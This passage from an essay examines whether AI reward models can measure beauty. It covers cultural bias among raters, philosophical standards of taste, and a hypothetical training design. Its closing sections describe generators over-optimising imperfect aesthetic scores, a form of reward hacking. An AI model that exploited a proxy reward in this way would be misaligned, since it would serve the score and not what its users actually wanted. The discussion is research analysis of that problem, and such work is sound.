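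Averaging can also turn the larger group's taste into the standard. Suppose 80 Americans and 20 Nigerians choose between two pictures, and all the Americans prefer one while all the Nigerians prefer the other. The Bradley–Terry formula will put the Americans' favourite ahead by about 1.39 points. It would do the same if all 100 people were American and 20 of them had unusual taste. If the engineer recruited 80 Nigerians and 20 Americans instead, the other picture would lead by the same amount.

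Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, gave each task to one person in Africa, one in Europe and one in Southeast Asia. They collected over 65,000 annotations of pictures of six everyday objects, such as cars and cooking pots. Judgements of which picture was more appealing varied between regions, and people sometimes contradicted each other about what made a picture appealing. Hall and colleagues advise against settling disagreements by majority vote, because a two-to-one result looks the same whether the dissenting rater is careless, has unusual taste or has a taste common in their region. They also recommend telling raters whether to follow a definition or use their own judgement, because raters in their study differed in which they did.

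### How much of taste is shared

If everyone had the same taste, it would hardly matter who did the rating. Brielmann and Pelli used the photograph ratings from their study of intense beauty to measure how far this is true. They attribute 19% of the variation to shared taste, meaning agreement between people, and 58% to private taste, meaning stable differences between them. The remaining 23% is inconsistency in a person's own ratings. (Their discussion gives 59% and 22%, presumably because of rounding.)

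The 19% is the average squared correlation between different people's ratings. Another 59 people then rated 45 photographs twice. The squared correlation between a person's two sets of ratings averaged 0.77, and subtracting 0.19 gives 0.58.

The subtraction is correct, but squaring the correlations underestimates how much people agree. If each rating is the sum of a shared part and a private part that vary equally, and nobody makes mistakes, then half of the variation is shared and two people's ratings correlate at 0.5. Squaring this gives 25%, half the true figure.

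The unsquared correlation between pairs of participants, which averaged 0.40, is a better estimate of shared taste. Another of Brielmann and Pelli's results supports this estimate. A photograph's average rating accounted for 36% of the variation in individual ratings, while another 14% was due to some people giving higher marks overall. With unsquared correlations, shared taste accounts for about 40% of the variation and private taste for at most 48%, a much more even split than the one-to-three ratio Brielmann and Pelli report. Under either estimate, private taste is large enough that a model of the average person will often be wrong about a particular person.

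Averaging over large groups hides these differences. When Brielmann and Pelli divided their participants into random halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976. But all the participants lived in the United States, so the study can't separate human nature from American culture as the source of their shared taste. An engineer who looked only at the averages might conclude too soon that there was a single standard of beauty and that the network had found it.

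### Agreement between cultures

Music provides a test of whether shared taste extends beyond one culture. Western listeners generally find consonant chords, such as two notes an octave or a fifth apart, more pleasant than dissonant ones, and theorists since ancient Greece have explained consonance by simple ratios between the notes. In 2016, Josh McDermott and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the Tsimane', a people in the Bolivian Amazon with little exposure to Western music, found consonant and dissonant chords equally pleasant. The Tsimane' could hear the difference between the chords and, like Americans, disliked rough sounds. Bolivians in towns and cities preferred consonance, but less strongly than Americans did.

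Daniel Bowling and colleagues replied in 2017 that an effect of culture doesn't rule out a biological contribution to the preference. A later study by McDermott's group suggests where that contribution might lie. In 2020 they reported that the Tsimane', like Americans, were more likely to mistake two notes for one when the notes formed a consonant interval, though they still didn't like such intervals more. People in both places therefore seem to perceive something similar in these sounds, while differing in whether it pleases them. A formula that scored chords by simple ratios could describe what people everywhere hear and still be wrong about what they enjoy. (The listeners rated pleasantness, so beauty might follow a different pattern.)

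Lee and colleagues found a sharper disagreement between five American and five Chinese raters, who judged 626 pictures on a five-point scale. Agreement within each group was fairly high, but the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12. One source of disagreement was food from convenience stores, which Americans associate with poor quality and Chinese people with fresh, reliable meals. Both groups recognised which culture each picture came from, so confusion about what the pictures showed didn't cause the disagreement. It was sharper partly because Lee and colleagues deliberately included many pictures that would divide the groups. Both groups gave clearly high or clearly low ratings to 266 of the 626. The correlation is therefore evidence that such disagreements exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are among ordinary pictures.

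Recruiting raters outside the West, the usual remedy, can replace one narrow group with another. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a data set of individuals' taste in art, fashion and landscapes, drew almost all its participants from East Asia. It notes that other populations might have different patterns of preference.

### Asking for an ugly picture

A criterion can also exclude minority taste within a culture. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested how reward models score pictures when someone deliberately asks for one most people would dislike. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions of ordinary scenes to request effects that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotions. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewrite.

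The reward models scored both pictures against the rewritten caption, so the picture that followed it better should have scored higher. Guo and colleagues used a large language model to judge which picture did, and checked its judgments against people's. For comparison, they also tested CLIP and a similar network, BLIP, neither of which had learned from people's preferences.

| Model | Chose the picture that fitted the request |
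|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

Guo and colleagues say the reward models performed very poorly, but this is true mainly of the last two. Only HPSv3 preferred the conventional picture most of the time, and PickScore did almost as well as CLIP. Still, the success of CLIP and BLIP shows that small networks could understand the requests.

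HPSv3 had particular trouble with unhappy faces. Guo and colleagues used editing software to change only the emotion in a picture of a happy person, then gave the models a caption that asked for the negative emotion. HPSv3 chose the right picture 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP scored 96%, 79% and 95%. An image generator trained partly on HPSv2.1's scores also readily produced happy faces but often gave people neutral or even cheerful expressions when the prompt asked for negative ones.

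HPSv3 gave *The Scream* 5.23, while typical polished images from AI generators can score between 10 and 15. Most of this gap comes from HPSv3 scoring the look of modern generated images higher, rather than from the figure's anguish, since roughly 10,000 other paintings that Guo and colleagues tested averaged only 5.86. Scores for different prompts are also hard to compare, like scores for candies and sonatas that raters never compared with each other.

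Guo and colleagues also tested deliberately rough photographs, such as blurred or badly exposed ones from the photography contests. For each of 2,928 photographs, they generated a clean picture of the same subject. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, even though the caption specified the rough effect.

Guo and colleagues accept that these models do what their makers built them to do, which is to find pictures that people generally like, but they object to the task itself. They argue that someone who asks for a bleak picture and gets a pretty one comes to think his own taste was wrong, and may adapt to the machine. They don't object to pleasing most people by default, but they think an explicit request should override that default. They also cite the philosopher Alice Helliwell, who doubts that AI should fully share human values in aesthetics.

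The reply is stronger for a model that is supposed to measure beauty. If someone asks for an ugly picture and gets one, the picture is a success, but a good criterion for beauty should still be able to give it a low score. The 300 prompts therefore mainly test whether a model follows instructions. The low scores for real paintings are more worrying, because many people find those paintings beautiful.

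HPSv3's training data may help to explain them. According to Guo and colleagues, about 89% of its annotators were between 18 and 40, and all of them had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to take part. Someone who preferred the unconventional picture could fail this test, and even if they passed, the filter that removed disputed pairs could still discard their choice.

### Reward models that know about cultures

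Some researchers are trying to make reward models detect cultural mistakes, which ordinary scores can miss. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a program repeatedly edited pictures from different countries, and an automatic aesthetic score fell along with people's ratings (correlation 0.78). But the score often stayed between 3.0 and 3.5 even when people's ratings fell to 1.0, because people also penalised the loss of cultural detail.

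Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained a model to detect details that a caption doesn't mention but that people from the country would expect. A picture of a Hindu wedding should probably include a sacred fire, for example, and one of feijoada, a Brazilian stew, should contain black beans, not green peas. The model receives a fixed instruction to consider family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals. Its last layer can also use the early visual information, so that the score can reflect small objects. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs of pictures, one of which people had judged more faithful to the culture than the other.

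The model chose the preferred picture 83.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o and 68.0% for PickScore. Without the instruction about culture, its accuracy fell to 74.7%. Part of its lead may be because Chang and Chen trained it on the same kind of pairs they used for the test, while the other models had no such training. They had removed about 9% of the pairs because people's scores for the two pictures were too close.

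Such a model can correct an evaluator that rewards a fork where people would expect chopsticks. It can't measure whether a picture is beautiful, since a dull snapshot of a wedding may have every detail right. It would catch some errors if used alongside a beauty score, but that score would still reflect the taste of whoever supplied its ratings. Chang and Chen have not yet used their model to train an image generator, so it is unclear whether doing so would improve the pictures or just fill them with expected objects.

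The model also treats each country as one culture, which Chang and Chen acknowledge is crude. Their training pairs come from *CulturalFrames* (2025), whose annotators sometimes noticed different problems in the same picture, or saw the same problem and scored it differently. Chang and Chen removed the close cases, which made the model easier to train but left less information in the training data about disagreements within a country.

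An easier approach is to tell a general-purpose language model whose taste to use. Lee and colleagues told their six models to answer as an American or as a Chinese person. When the role matched the culture in the picture, the average error against that culture's raters was 0.81 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.09 when it didn't. But on Chinese pictures, five of the six models remained closer to the Chinese raters even when told to answer as Americans.

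Part of this lean toward China came from the models' reluctance to give low marks. They rarely gave a 1 or a 2, while the Americans had rated many of the Chinese pictures low, so avoiding low marks brought the models closer to the more generous group. Lee and colleagues found that part of the lean remained after instructions had corrected some of this reluctance. Showing the models five examples of the American raters' scores tended to move the models' ratings of Chinese pictures further from the Americans'.

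## Proposals for a standard that no single culture sets

An engineer who tells a language model to answer as an American or as a Chinese person still has to decide whose taste to use. A fixed formula such as compression progress doesn't remove the problem, because its result depends on what the observer has already seen. Four proposals are meant to avoid favouring one culture: choosing better judges, looking at what attracts other species, comparing neural networks, and letting a machine develop its own taste.

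### Hume's judges

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), starts with the case against a standard. A belief can be false because it concerns something outside the mind, but a feeling refers only to itself, so a thousand people can respond differently to a poem and all be right. Hume agrees that beauty is not a quality in things, but he points out that nobody treats all tastes as equal. Someone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain.

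His own argument has four steps:

1. Human minds are alike enough that certain qualities in objects naturally please them and others displease them.
2. This response can fail, just as a fever spoils a person's sense of taste.
3. The feelings that count are therefore those of people whose faculties work well and who judge in good conditions.
4. Few people qualify, and the joint verdict of those who do is the standard of taste.

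Commentators disagree about how to read Hume's essay. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, finds hints of at least four standards in it, including rules, an ideal spectator and the test of time. The standard based on good judges is the easiest for an engineer to use, because Hume lists five requirements for such judges and each suggests a way to choose raters.

| Requirement | Hume's reason | A possible test for raters |
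|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | Coarse perception misses small merits and faults | Mistune one note slightly and see who notices |
| Practice | First impressions are hurried and confused | Repeat the same work on several days and see whether the ratings settle |
| Comparison | People who know only poor work overrate it | Check that raters know work from many periods and countries |
| Freedom from prejudice | Friendship, rivalry and local custom distort judgement | Change the artist's name or nationality and see whether the rating moves |
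| Good sense | A judge must grasp how the parts serve the whole | Ask what a particular scene contributes to a play |

The makers of HPSv3 selected annotators by their verdicts, whereas Hume's requirements are meant to select people by how they judge.

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one objects to a hint of leather and the other to a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

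The usual objection to Hume is that he argues in a circle, defining good art as what good judges approve of and good judges as people who approve of good art. Hume anticipates this by asking how anyone could tell true critics from pretenders. He answers that such questions are "questions of fact, not of sentiment", so people can argue about whether a critic is prejudiced just as they argue about other facts.

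This answer works well for prejudice and practice, but not for delicacy. The key proves that the wine contained iron and leather, but not that the wine would have been better without them. A machine that detects every mistuned note might still not be a good judge of music, because a judge also has to respond to the qualities that matter. Hume says the best way to establish delicacy is to appeal to models that have won the "uniform consent and experience of nations and ages". Comparison has the same weakness, because the judge must already know "superior beauties", and somebody has to say which those are.

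A defender could reply that the circle is harmless because we can use works that have pleased many peoples for centuries to find good judges, and then ask those judges about new works. But the standard then depends on the starting works. Hume's evidence for Homer is that Athens and Rome once admired him and that Paris and London still do, but all four cities belong to one literary tradition. He also remarks that a crude painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration, without asking what an Indian judge might think of European painting.

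Even Hume's European examples are inconsistent. He claims that the Roman playwright Terence has a universal empire over people's minds, but a few paragraphs later he says that French and English audiences don't enjoy Terence's *Andria* because its heroine never appears on stage. He can explain this by saying that learned people make allowances for ancient customs, but then the consent that matters comes from people with a particular education.

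An engineer could do better by starting with works that have lasted in several traditions with little contact between them, and by recruiting judges from each tradition. There might not be many such works. Hume did not expect the judges to agree about everything. He thought differences of temperament and national custom could be "entirely blameless", so that a man might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. In such cases, he says, we look in vain for a standard. So when qualified judges remain divided along cultural lines, a panel chosen by his rule should report separate verdicts instead of averaging them.

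Hume suggests one kind of evidence that doesn't depend on the starting works. He says many people have only a faint sense of beauty when left to themselves, but can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. Experimenters could have critics from each of two cultures explain what they admire to the other culture's public, and see which ratings rise and stay up. Some critics should praise features chosen at random, to test whether the public is only being polite.

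Hume's five requirements for a good judge don't separate beauty from other pleasures. He stresses how closely taste in art resembles taste in food and drink, and the same requirements could be used to choose judges of candy. An engineer would get better labels from better judges, but would still have to ask them whether a candy was beautiful or merely delicious.

### Why people like flowers

The physicist David Deutsch looks for a standard that doesn't even depend on being human. OnFiction's *David Deutsch on Objective Beauty* (2012) summarises the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and a newspaper review, The Independent's *The Beginning of Infinity*, fills in some of the steps:

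1. Flowers evolved to attract insects, yet people reliably find them beautiful.
2. People and insects share no knowledge that could explain this, and it isn't due to inborn human preferences for particular colours, contrasts or shapes.
3. Members of one species can use a private code, as when a single chemical draws a moth to its mate. Plants and insects have no such code, so flowers have to attract insects by a standard that belongs to neither.
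4. In terms of signalling, one person can be as different from another as a plant is from an animal. People therefore have to use the same standard among themselves, and recognise it in flowers.

Deutsch concludes that there are two kinds of beauty. One is parochial, meaning local to a species, a culture or an individual. A hippo, for example, is beautiful to its mate but not to us. The other is universal and "as objective as the laws of physics".

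Charles Darwin and the ornithologist Richard Prum offer a different explanation of beauty in nature. Prum (2014), in *Duck Sex, Aesthetic Evolution, and the Origin of Beauty*, argues that animals' subjective experience is itself a source of natural variety, and that flowers, birdsong and plumage look and sound as they do because of it. Taste and display can then evolve together without any outside standard. Suppose some peahens like slightly longer tails. Their sons tend to inherit the tails and their daughters the preference, so each becomes more common as the other spreads. If the first peahens had happened to like blue feet, the same process might have produced peacocks with blue feet instead of long tails.

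Darwin thought that human taste also evolved through courtship. As the magazine Prospect explains his idea, beautiful things excite people because they reveal an artist who is likely to be unusually skilled. This version is less arbitrary, since skill is useful in a mate, but it doesn't easily explain the beauty of a sunset unless people respond to nature as if somebody had made it.

The view that taste is arbitrary can explain why bees like flowers, but not why people like them too, and Deutsch's argument gets its force from this gap. But people also admire peacocks and nightingales, whose displays evolved for their own species. According to Deutsch's third premise, such displays can rely on a private code, so we should not expect people to find them beautiful. He could say that our liking for peacocks is a coincidence, but then our liking for flowers could be one too.

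The second premise is also doubtful. A symmetrical, brightly coloured shape stands out against leaves to almost any eye, and people tend to like what they can perceive easily. Sheldrake notes in *Why is There So Much Beauty in the World?* that most flowers have simple symmetrical forms. People and bees might therefore agree about flowers because they face similar problems in seeing. This would still give an engineer a standard no culture had set, but the standard would hold only for creatures that see roughly as we do, and it would cover prettiness better than beauty.

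Sheldrake adds that coloured cardboard can attract bees, so flowers seem far more beautiful than they need to be. If he is right, attracting insects doesn't explain most of their beauty. Deutsch could reply that a real flower has to compete with the flowers next to it, which is harder than attracting a bee with cardboard.

A fair test would use wild flowers, because gardeners have spent centuries breeding roses and tulips to please people. It would also include flowers that attract flies by smelling of rotting meat, since these signal to another species too but don't appeal to people. Deutsch could reasonably say that these flowers copy a signal flies already followed, but he would need to say in advance which flowers copy a signal and which use the universal one.

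Even if the argument succeeded, a program would need something to measure. The Independent mentions graded curves, symmetry with subtle variations, and colour harmonies, but these extend Birkhoff's list and face Sibley's objection too. Deutsch's view of science suggests a more promising measure. He holds that a good explanation is "hard to vary", meaning that changes to its details would ruin it, and that art can aim at good explanations too. A program could alter a work's details at random and count how often the work gets worse.

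This test separates two of the difficult cases fairly well. The proof about prime numbers fails if it adds 2 instead of 1, because the list 2 and 3 then gives 8, which has no new prime factor. Changing a candy from strawberry to lemon doesn't ruin it. But although a computer can check a proof, a person has to judge whether an altered painting is worse, which brings human taste back in. Another problem is that a password is harder to vary than any painting, since one wrong character makes it useless.

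### Do neural networks agree about beauty?

Rusnak looks for objective beauty in the way neural networks represent pictures. He builds on a hypothesis that networks with different designs and training data become more alike as they improve, because they are all learning about the same world. He measures how alike two networks are by how much the nearest neighbours of each picture in one network overlap with those in the other.

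Pictures are neighbours if a network turns them into similar lists of numbers. To compare two networks, one gives both of them the same *N* pictures and finds the *k* nearest neighbours of each picture in each network. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common:

$$m = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{k}$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two sets of neighbours for picture *i*. If six of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a lighthouse are the same in both networks, that picture contributes 0.6. Two networks that arranged a thousand pictures at random would score about 0.01.

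Rusnak used ratings to sort photographs from AVA, the collection of contest entries, into aesthetic, unaesthetic and ambiguous groups. He compared the network DINOv2-Large with four others. The networks agreed more about the aesthetic photographs than about the rest. This was true even of ChineseCLIP, which learned almost entirely from Chinese data, and of VICReg, which learned from images without captions. He concludes that beautiful images have a structure that isn't just a product of social convention.

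Rusnak also tested two other explanations. The first was that the networks agree about aesthetic photographs because these resemble their training images. He found that in most layers of the networks, the aesthetic photographs lay further than the others from a sample of ImageNet, a large collection of web images. The second was that the aesthetic photographs show fewer kinds of things, which he found does increase agreement. The difference remained when he had a program label every picture, kept only one picture per label in each group, and added a collection of mostly Asian art that Chinese people had rated.

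These checks are sensible, but they don't remove human influence from the training data. Rusnak says that people mostly photograph and upload what they find attractive, and that human intentions shape every part of a deep learning system. VICReg had no captions, but it learned from photographs that people chose to take. If photographers in many countries favour a sharp subject against a soft background, different networks will all be trained on such pictures. ImageNet is a fair comparison for VICReg, which learned only from it, but the other networks learned from different collections.

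The clarity of the photographs could also explain the result. A sharp photograph of one bird gives any network the same obvious features, whereas in a dark, cluttered snapshot one network may respond to the lamp and another to the carpet. Contest voters tend to give such snapshots lower scores. Keeping one picture per label doesn't rule this out, because the labelling program has to pick one of its thousand labels even for a picture it can't make out. Rusnak could test this explanation by comparing how much the networks agree about sharp catalogue photographs of plumbing parts and about misty landscapes. If they agreed more about the plumbing parts, he would have measured something closer to ease of recognition than to beauty.

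The ratings come from people too, and the ratings determine which pictures belong in the aesthetic group. At most, the result could show that pictures some people rate highly share something that networks can detect. That may well be true across cultures, and the Chinese data give this some support, although Chinese artists and raters have seen plenty of Western pictures. The result wouldn't show that beauty would exist without people. Rusnak doesn't claim this either, since he calls the structure of beauty objective but "human-mediated".

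To rule out the influence of training data, researchers could train networks on footage that nobody had framed or selected, such as video from cameras drifting down a river. If those networks also agreed more about highly rated pictures, that would show that networks can learn the structure such pictures share from the physical world alone. It would not explain why people experience that structure as beauty.

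The measure would be awkward to use as a criterion. A picture's neighbours depend on which other pictures are in the set, so its score would change whenever the engineer changed the set. Rusnak also compared pictures with high and low ratings, not beautiful pictures with merely pleasant ones, so networks might agree just as closely about well-lit photographs of food.

### Should a machine have its own taste?

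Researchers who want AI to act on human values usually have moral values in mind. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that the problem covers aesthetic values too, but that here we should not want a machine to share our values completely. She supports the philosopher Martin Peterson's "moderate" view, on which AI should share some human values but not necessarily all of them. Her reasoning, as she explains it in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Alice Helliwell*, runs roughly as follows:

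1. A machine has to learn what people value from their preferences and behaviour.
2. People often fail to see the value of new art, as happened with Van Gogh.
3. A machine that matched people's present taste would therefore never make anything like a Van Gogh.
4. It would be a loss to miss such works, so the match should not be complete.

Helliwell gives examples of how a machine's taste might differ from ours. Some image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, whereas people do the opposite. Such a system might infer from people's love of landscapes that they love green, not trees. A machine might also have a different threshold for boredom and value a long series of almost identical pictures. Helliwell thinks people already find something new in the weirdness of AI images, because no human artist would produce failures like their extra fingers and misplaced features. Vlaad (2026),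 in a doctoral thesis, likewise argues that some AI-generated artworks have unique aesthetic properties.

The podcast's hosts suggest that new art may only uncover values that people already hold. Stravinsky's audience may have wanted beauty without knowing that so much dissonance could provide it, so a machine fully aligned with their deeper values could still have written *The Rite of Spring*. Helliwell replies that a machine couldn't learn values that people are unaware of and don't act on, though she says she would concede the point if someone solved that problem. Her argument counts more against copying people's current preferences than against sharing their values. Image generators offer evidence that such copying is a real danger. Guo and colleagues found that they defaulted to conventional beauty even when users asked for something else.

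Helliwell wants limits on how far machines pursue their own taste. She imagines a machine that learns about restaurants where people dine in the dark to heighten their other senses, and decides to improve on the idea by permanently damaging people's eyesight.

If a machine developed a taste of its own, people would have to work out whether it was a taste for beauty. Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, suggests that machines might create forms of beauty too complex for people and have to simplify them for us, as a chess program can play below its strength. Winning can show that a chess program's baffling moves are good, but music has no such test, so a machine's preference for certain sounds could be a new taste or just a fault in its training.

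One way to test whether a machine has detected beauty that people have missed is to wait and see whether they come to agree, as they did with Van Gogh. The test needs a comparison, because many rejected painters have stayed rejected, and people often come to like things a little more just by seeing them repeatedly. Experimenters could have people live for a year with pictures the machine had chosen and equally strange ones it had rejected, without saying which were which. If people came to find only the chosen pictures beautiful, the machine had probably detected something before they did. The test would still rely on human judgement, but at a later date.

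Even if people never come to share the machine's preference, they could still apply the tests drawn from Kant and Matthen, such as how the machine responds to dissent and whether it stays with its favourites. Passing these tests could show that the preference works like an aesthetic one. As with the crossword, though, it wouldn't show that the machine had found beauty rather than something merely interesting.

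The remaining evidence is how far the machine agrees with people about ordinary cases. We translate a foreign word as "beautiful" because its speakers apply it to enough of the things we call beautiful. If a machine picked out sunsets, songs and elegant proofs, left out sugar and relief, and also included a texture we did not find beautiful, we would have a reason to look at the texture again. We would have no reason to call its standard one of beauty if it picked out only the texture. Helliwell's machine would therefore need to share much of human taste before anyone could recognise the rest of its taste as a new kind of beauty.

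## Combining the criteria and using them as a reward

No single criterion so far separates beauty from every other pleasure, but an engineer could combine several. The design below is an untested illustration, and its numbers are hypothetical.

### Training on contrast pairs

Imagine a program that reads descriptions of experiences, sometimes with a picture, and scores their beauty. To train it, an engineer asks people to rate each experience for pleasure and, on another day, for beauty, both from 1 to 7. The delay makes it harder to copy one answer into the other. One person's ratings might look like this:

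| Experience | Pleasure | Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a sunset over a lake | 6 | 6 |
| Relief when a toothache stops | 6 | 2 |
| Looking at a painted portrait of a plain old man | 5 | 6 |
| Looking at a snapshot of an attractive stranger | 5 | 3 |

A preference score that tracked pleasure would be the same for the relief and the sunset, and lower for the portrait. The engineer instead makes contrast pairs of the sunset with the relief and the portrait with the snapshot, then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a network to give the more beautiful member of each pair a higher score.

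When the two items in a contrast pair are matched for pleasure, a network can't use pleasure to tell which is more beautiful. Suppose that in 800 of 1,000 ordinary comparisons, the more beautiful item is also the more pleasant one. A network that has learned to judge only pleasantness will get 80% of them right. On contrast pairs, it will give both items equal scores and do no better than chance, so it can improve only by learning something else that distinguishes them.

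This doesn't teach the network to ignore pleasure, however. Suppose its score is

$$s = w_P P + w_F F$$

where *P* is pleasure, *F* is some other feature, such as how well the parts fit together, and the *w*s are weights that the network learns. In a matched pair, both members have the same *P*, so their scores differ by $w_F(F_a - F_b)$, and $w_P$ drops out. Contrast pairs alone would leave $w_P$ wherever it started, and the finished score might still rank a large pay rise above a quiet landscape. The engineer therefore also needs pairs that differ in pleasure but not in beauty, such as a pay rise and a plain cracker, with a tie as the correct answer. If the two have the same *F*, any weight on pleasure now increases the penalty.

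### What matching can miss

The closest working precedent comes from Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*. They wanted a reward model to judge whether a picture fits its caption, but in ordinary preference data the better-fitting picture may also be the better-looking one. They therefore paired a single picture with a correct caption and an incorrect one, so that the picture's looks couldn't explain the answer. Mixing these pairs with ordinary ones improved both the model's understanding of pictures and its predictions of what people prefer. Ordinary pairs alone had not done this. HPSv3 was trained on more than a million of them and scored 76.5% on tests of visual understanding, compared with 89.4% for the general-purpose model it was built from.

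An engineer can't hold pleasure fixed as exactly as a picture, because pleasure ratings vary partly by chance. Brielmann and colleagues found that people remembered relief as less pleasant than beauty, so a relief memory rated 6 for pleasure is more likely than a beautiful memory with the same rating to have been rated too high. Suppose relief memories average 5, beautiful memories average 6, and 80% of the variation in ratings reflects real differences in pleasure. The true average would then be about 5.8 for relief memories rated 6, and 6 for beautiful memories rated 6. The network could learn from this small difference in pleasure. A second round of pleasure ratings would reveal the difference, and the engineer could then adjust the matching.

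The pairs might also differ in subject matter. Brielmann and colleagues analysed their participants' written memories and found that the leading themes in beautiful memories included weather, beaches and vacations, while those in relief memories included driving, pain and negative emotion. A network could tell many sunsets from many reliefs by detecting a beach, and would then give a high score to an ugly beach resort. Some pairs should therefore share a subject, such as two equally pleasant evenings on the same beach.

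For portraits, the engineer could pair a painting and a snapshot of the same sitter, which would keep attraction to the person roughly constant. An example from Mannering and colleagues shows why this is useful. They used GPT-Image-2 to make an unattractive version, with the same structure, of an attractive face generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older model from 2022. Four preference models all scored the attractive face higher, despite the visible flaws in the picture.

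### Adding checks from philosophy and psychology

The score might sort new contrast pairs correctly for the wrong reason, so the engineer could look for other differences that philosophers and psychologists would expect between beauty and an equally strong pleasure.

| Check | With people | With a machine's own states |
|---|---|---|
| Value without consumption | Ask how much they enjoy something when they may only attend to it | Needs a machine that gains something by consuming, such as a game character that must eat |
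| Persistence on repetition | Repeat the experience over several weeks and measure how enjoyment changes | Needs a machine that goes on learning |
| Effect of distraction | Add a memory task and compare the loss of enjoyment for equally pleasant things | Restrict the machine's working memory and compare how far its valuations fall |

A network that only scores pictures has no appetite and doesn't change between viewings. It would pass the first two checks for every picture, even a picture of candy, so the results would be meaningless. To find out whether the score predicts human judgements of beauty, the engineer has to run the checks on people. Running them on a machine instead tests whether the machine has a state that works like the human one.

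The engineer should keep the results of these checks out of the training data so that they remain an independent test. Among equally pleasant experiences, those with high beauty scores should lose less of their pleasure when people may only attend to them, and their pleasure should fade less over several weeks. No single check is decisive, but if none showed a difference, the engineer would have to suspect either the score or the theories behind the checks.

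### If beauty is only strong pleasure

The design fails if beauty is just pleasure above some threshold, because experiences matched for pleasure could then never differ in beauty. The engineer would still find some pairs with different beauty ratings, because people are inconsistent, but the differences would disappear when the same people rated the pairs again. A network could memorise these inconsistent ratings, but it would then do no better than chance on new pairs. On 400 new pairs, a network that guessed would get about 200 right and seldom more than 220, so 240 correct answers would be good evidence that it had learned a real difference, provided the pairs came from many people and were well matched.

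A result near 200 wouldn't prove that beauty is only strong pleasure, though. Each person might have a stable sense of beauty that few others share. Raters would then make the same judgments a month later but disagree with one another, and a network trained on everybody's pairs would find no common pattern. In that case, the engineer should train a separate score for each person.

### One score or several

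Matching images for pleasure does not control for the raters' upbringing. Suppose 80% of raters in one country find the portrait more beautiful than the snapshot, but only 30% in another country do. If the engineer recruits equal numbers from both, 55% of all raters choose the portrait, and the Bradley–Terry formula puts it ahead by 0.20, which is almost a tie. That result describes neither country, since separate scores would put the portrait ahead by 1.39 in the first and behind by 0.85 in the second.

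Even the matching may not work across countries. Among memories given the top beauty rating in a study by Brielmann and colleagues, Indian participants rated perceived universality 6.36 out of 7 on average, and Americans 5.43. The two groups may have felt differently or used the scale differently, and the same doubt applies to pleasure ratings. The engineer should therefore match experiences within one person's ratings.

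Reporting a separate score for each country would show a user that the portrait divides people, but an agent choosing one picture for a wall still needs a rule. It could choose the picture with the highest average, the one that no group dislikes, or the favourite of the people who will live with it. The ratings can't determine which rule is right or what should count as a group.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied deliberately unattractive pictures. Their poster, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Artistic Expression*, recommends recruiting diverse raters and letting users control how strongly a preference score affects the result. They warn that reducing aesthetics to one number leads to "value capture", in which the goal changes from making aesthetic images to making images that score high.

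### From recognising beauty to producing it

A program that recognises beauty scores and sorts things that already exist. When an engineer uses those scores to reward a generator, the generator learns to make things that score well, and scores that were accurate enough for sorting may not be accurate enough for training.

Suppose people rated more colourful photographs as slightly more beautiful, so the network learned to add 0.1 points for each step of colour saturation. The photographs vary by only five steps, so saturation never makes a difference of more than 0.5, and the score ranks them well. But a generator can turn the colour up by fifty steps and gain 5 points, perhaps more than it could gain by improving the composition. Nobody rated pictures that garish, so the data don't show where more colour stops helping. Contrast pairs have the same limitation, because people can match only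 the things they have been given to rate. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that reward models are accurate only on the kinds of images they learned from, while training quickly pushes a generator towards other kinds.

Training also magnifies small errors. Engineers often penalise a generator for moving away from its original behaviour, with a weight β. He and colleagues show that, at the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the relative probability of two pictures is

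$$\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)} = \frac{p_0(x_1)}{p_0(x_2)} \, e^{(S_1 - S_2)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the original generator's probability for each picture and *S* is its score. Suppose two pictures are equally beautiful and were equally likely at first, but the score of the garish one is 0.5 too high. When the program is only sorting, this puts one picture slightly out of place. In a generator trained with β = 0.1, it makes the garish picture about 148 times as likely as the other. With β = 1, the ratio is only about 1.6, but any real improvement in beauty also has much less effect.

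This can happen even when the score correlates well with beauty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives the example of simulated cars rewarded for their average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, yet the trained cars did worse on the true reward than typical human drivers. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) also reports failures where the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated.

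### How generators have over-optimised

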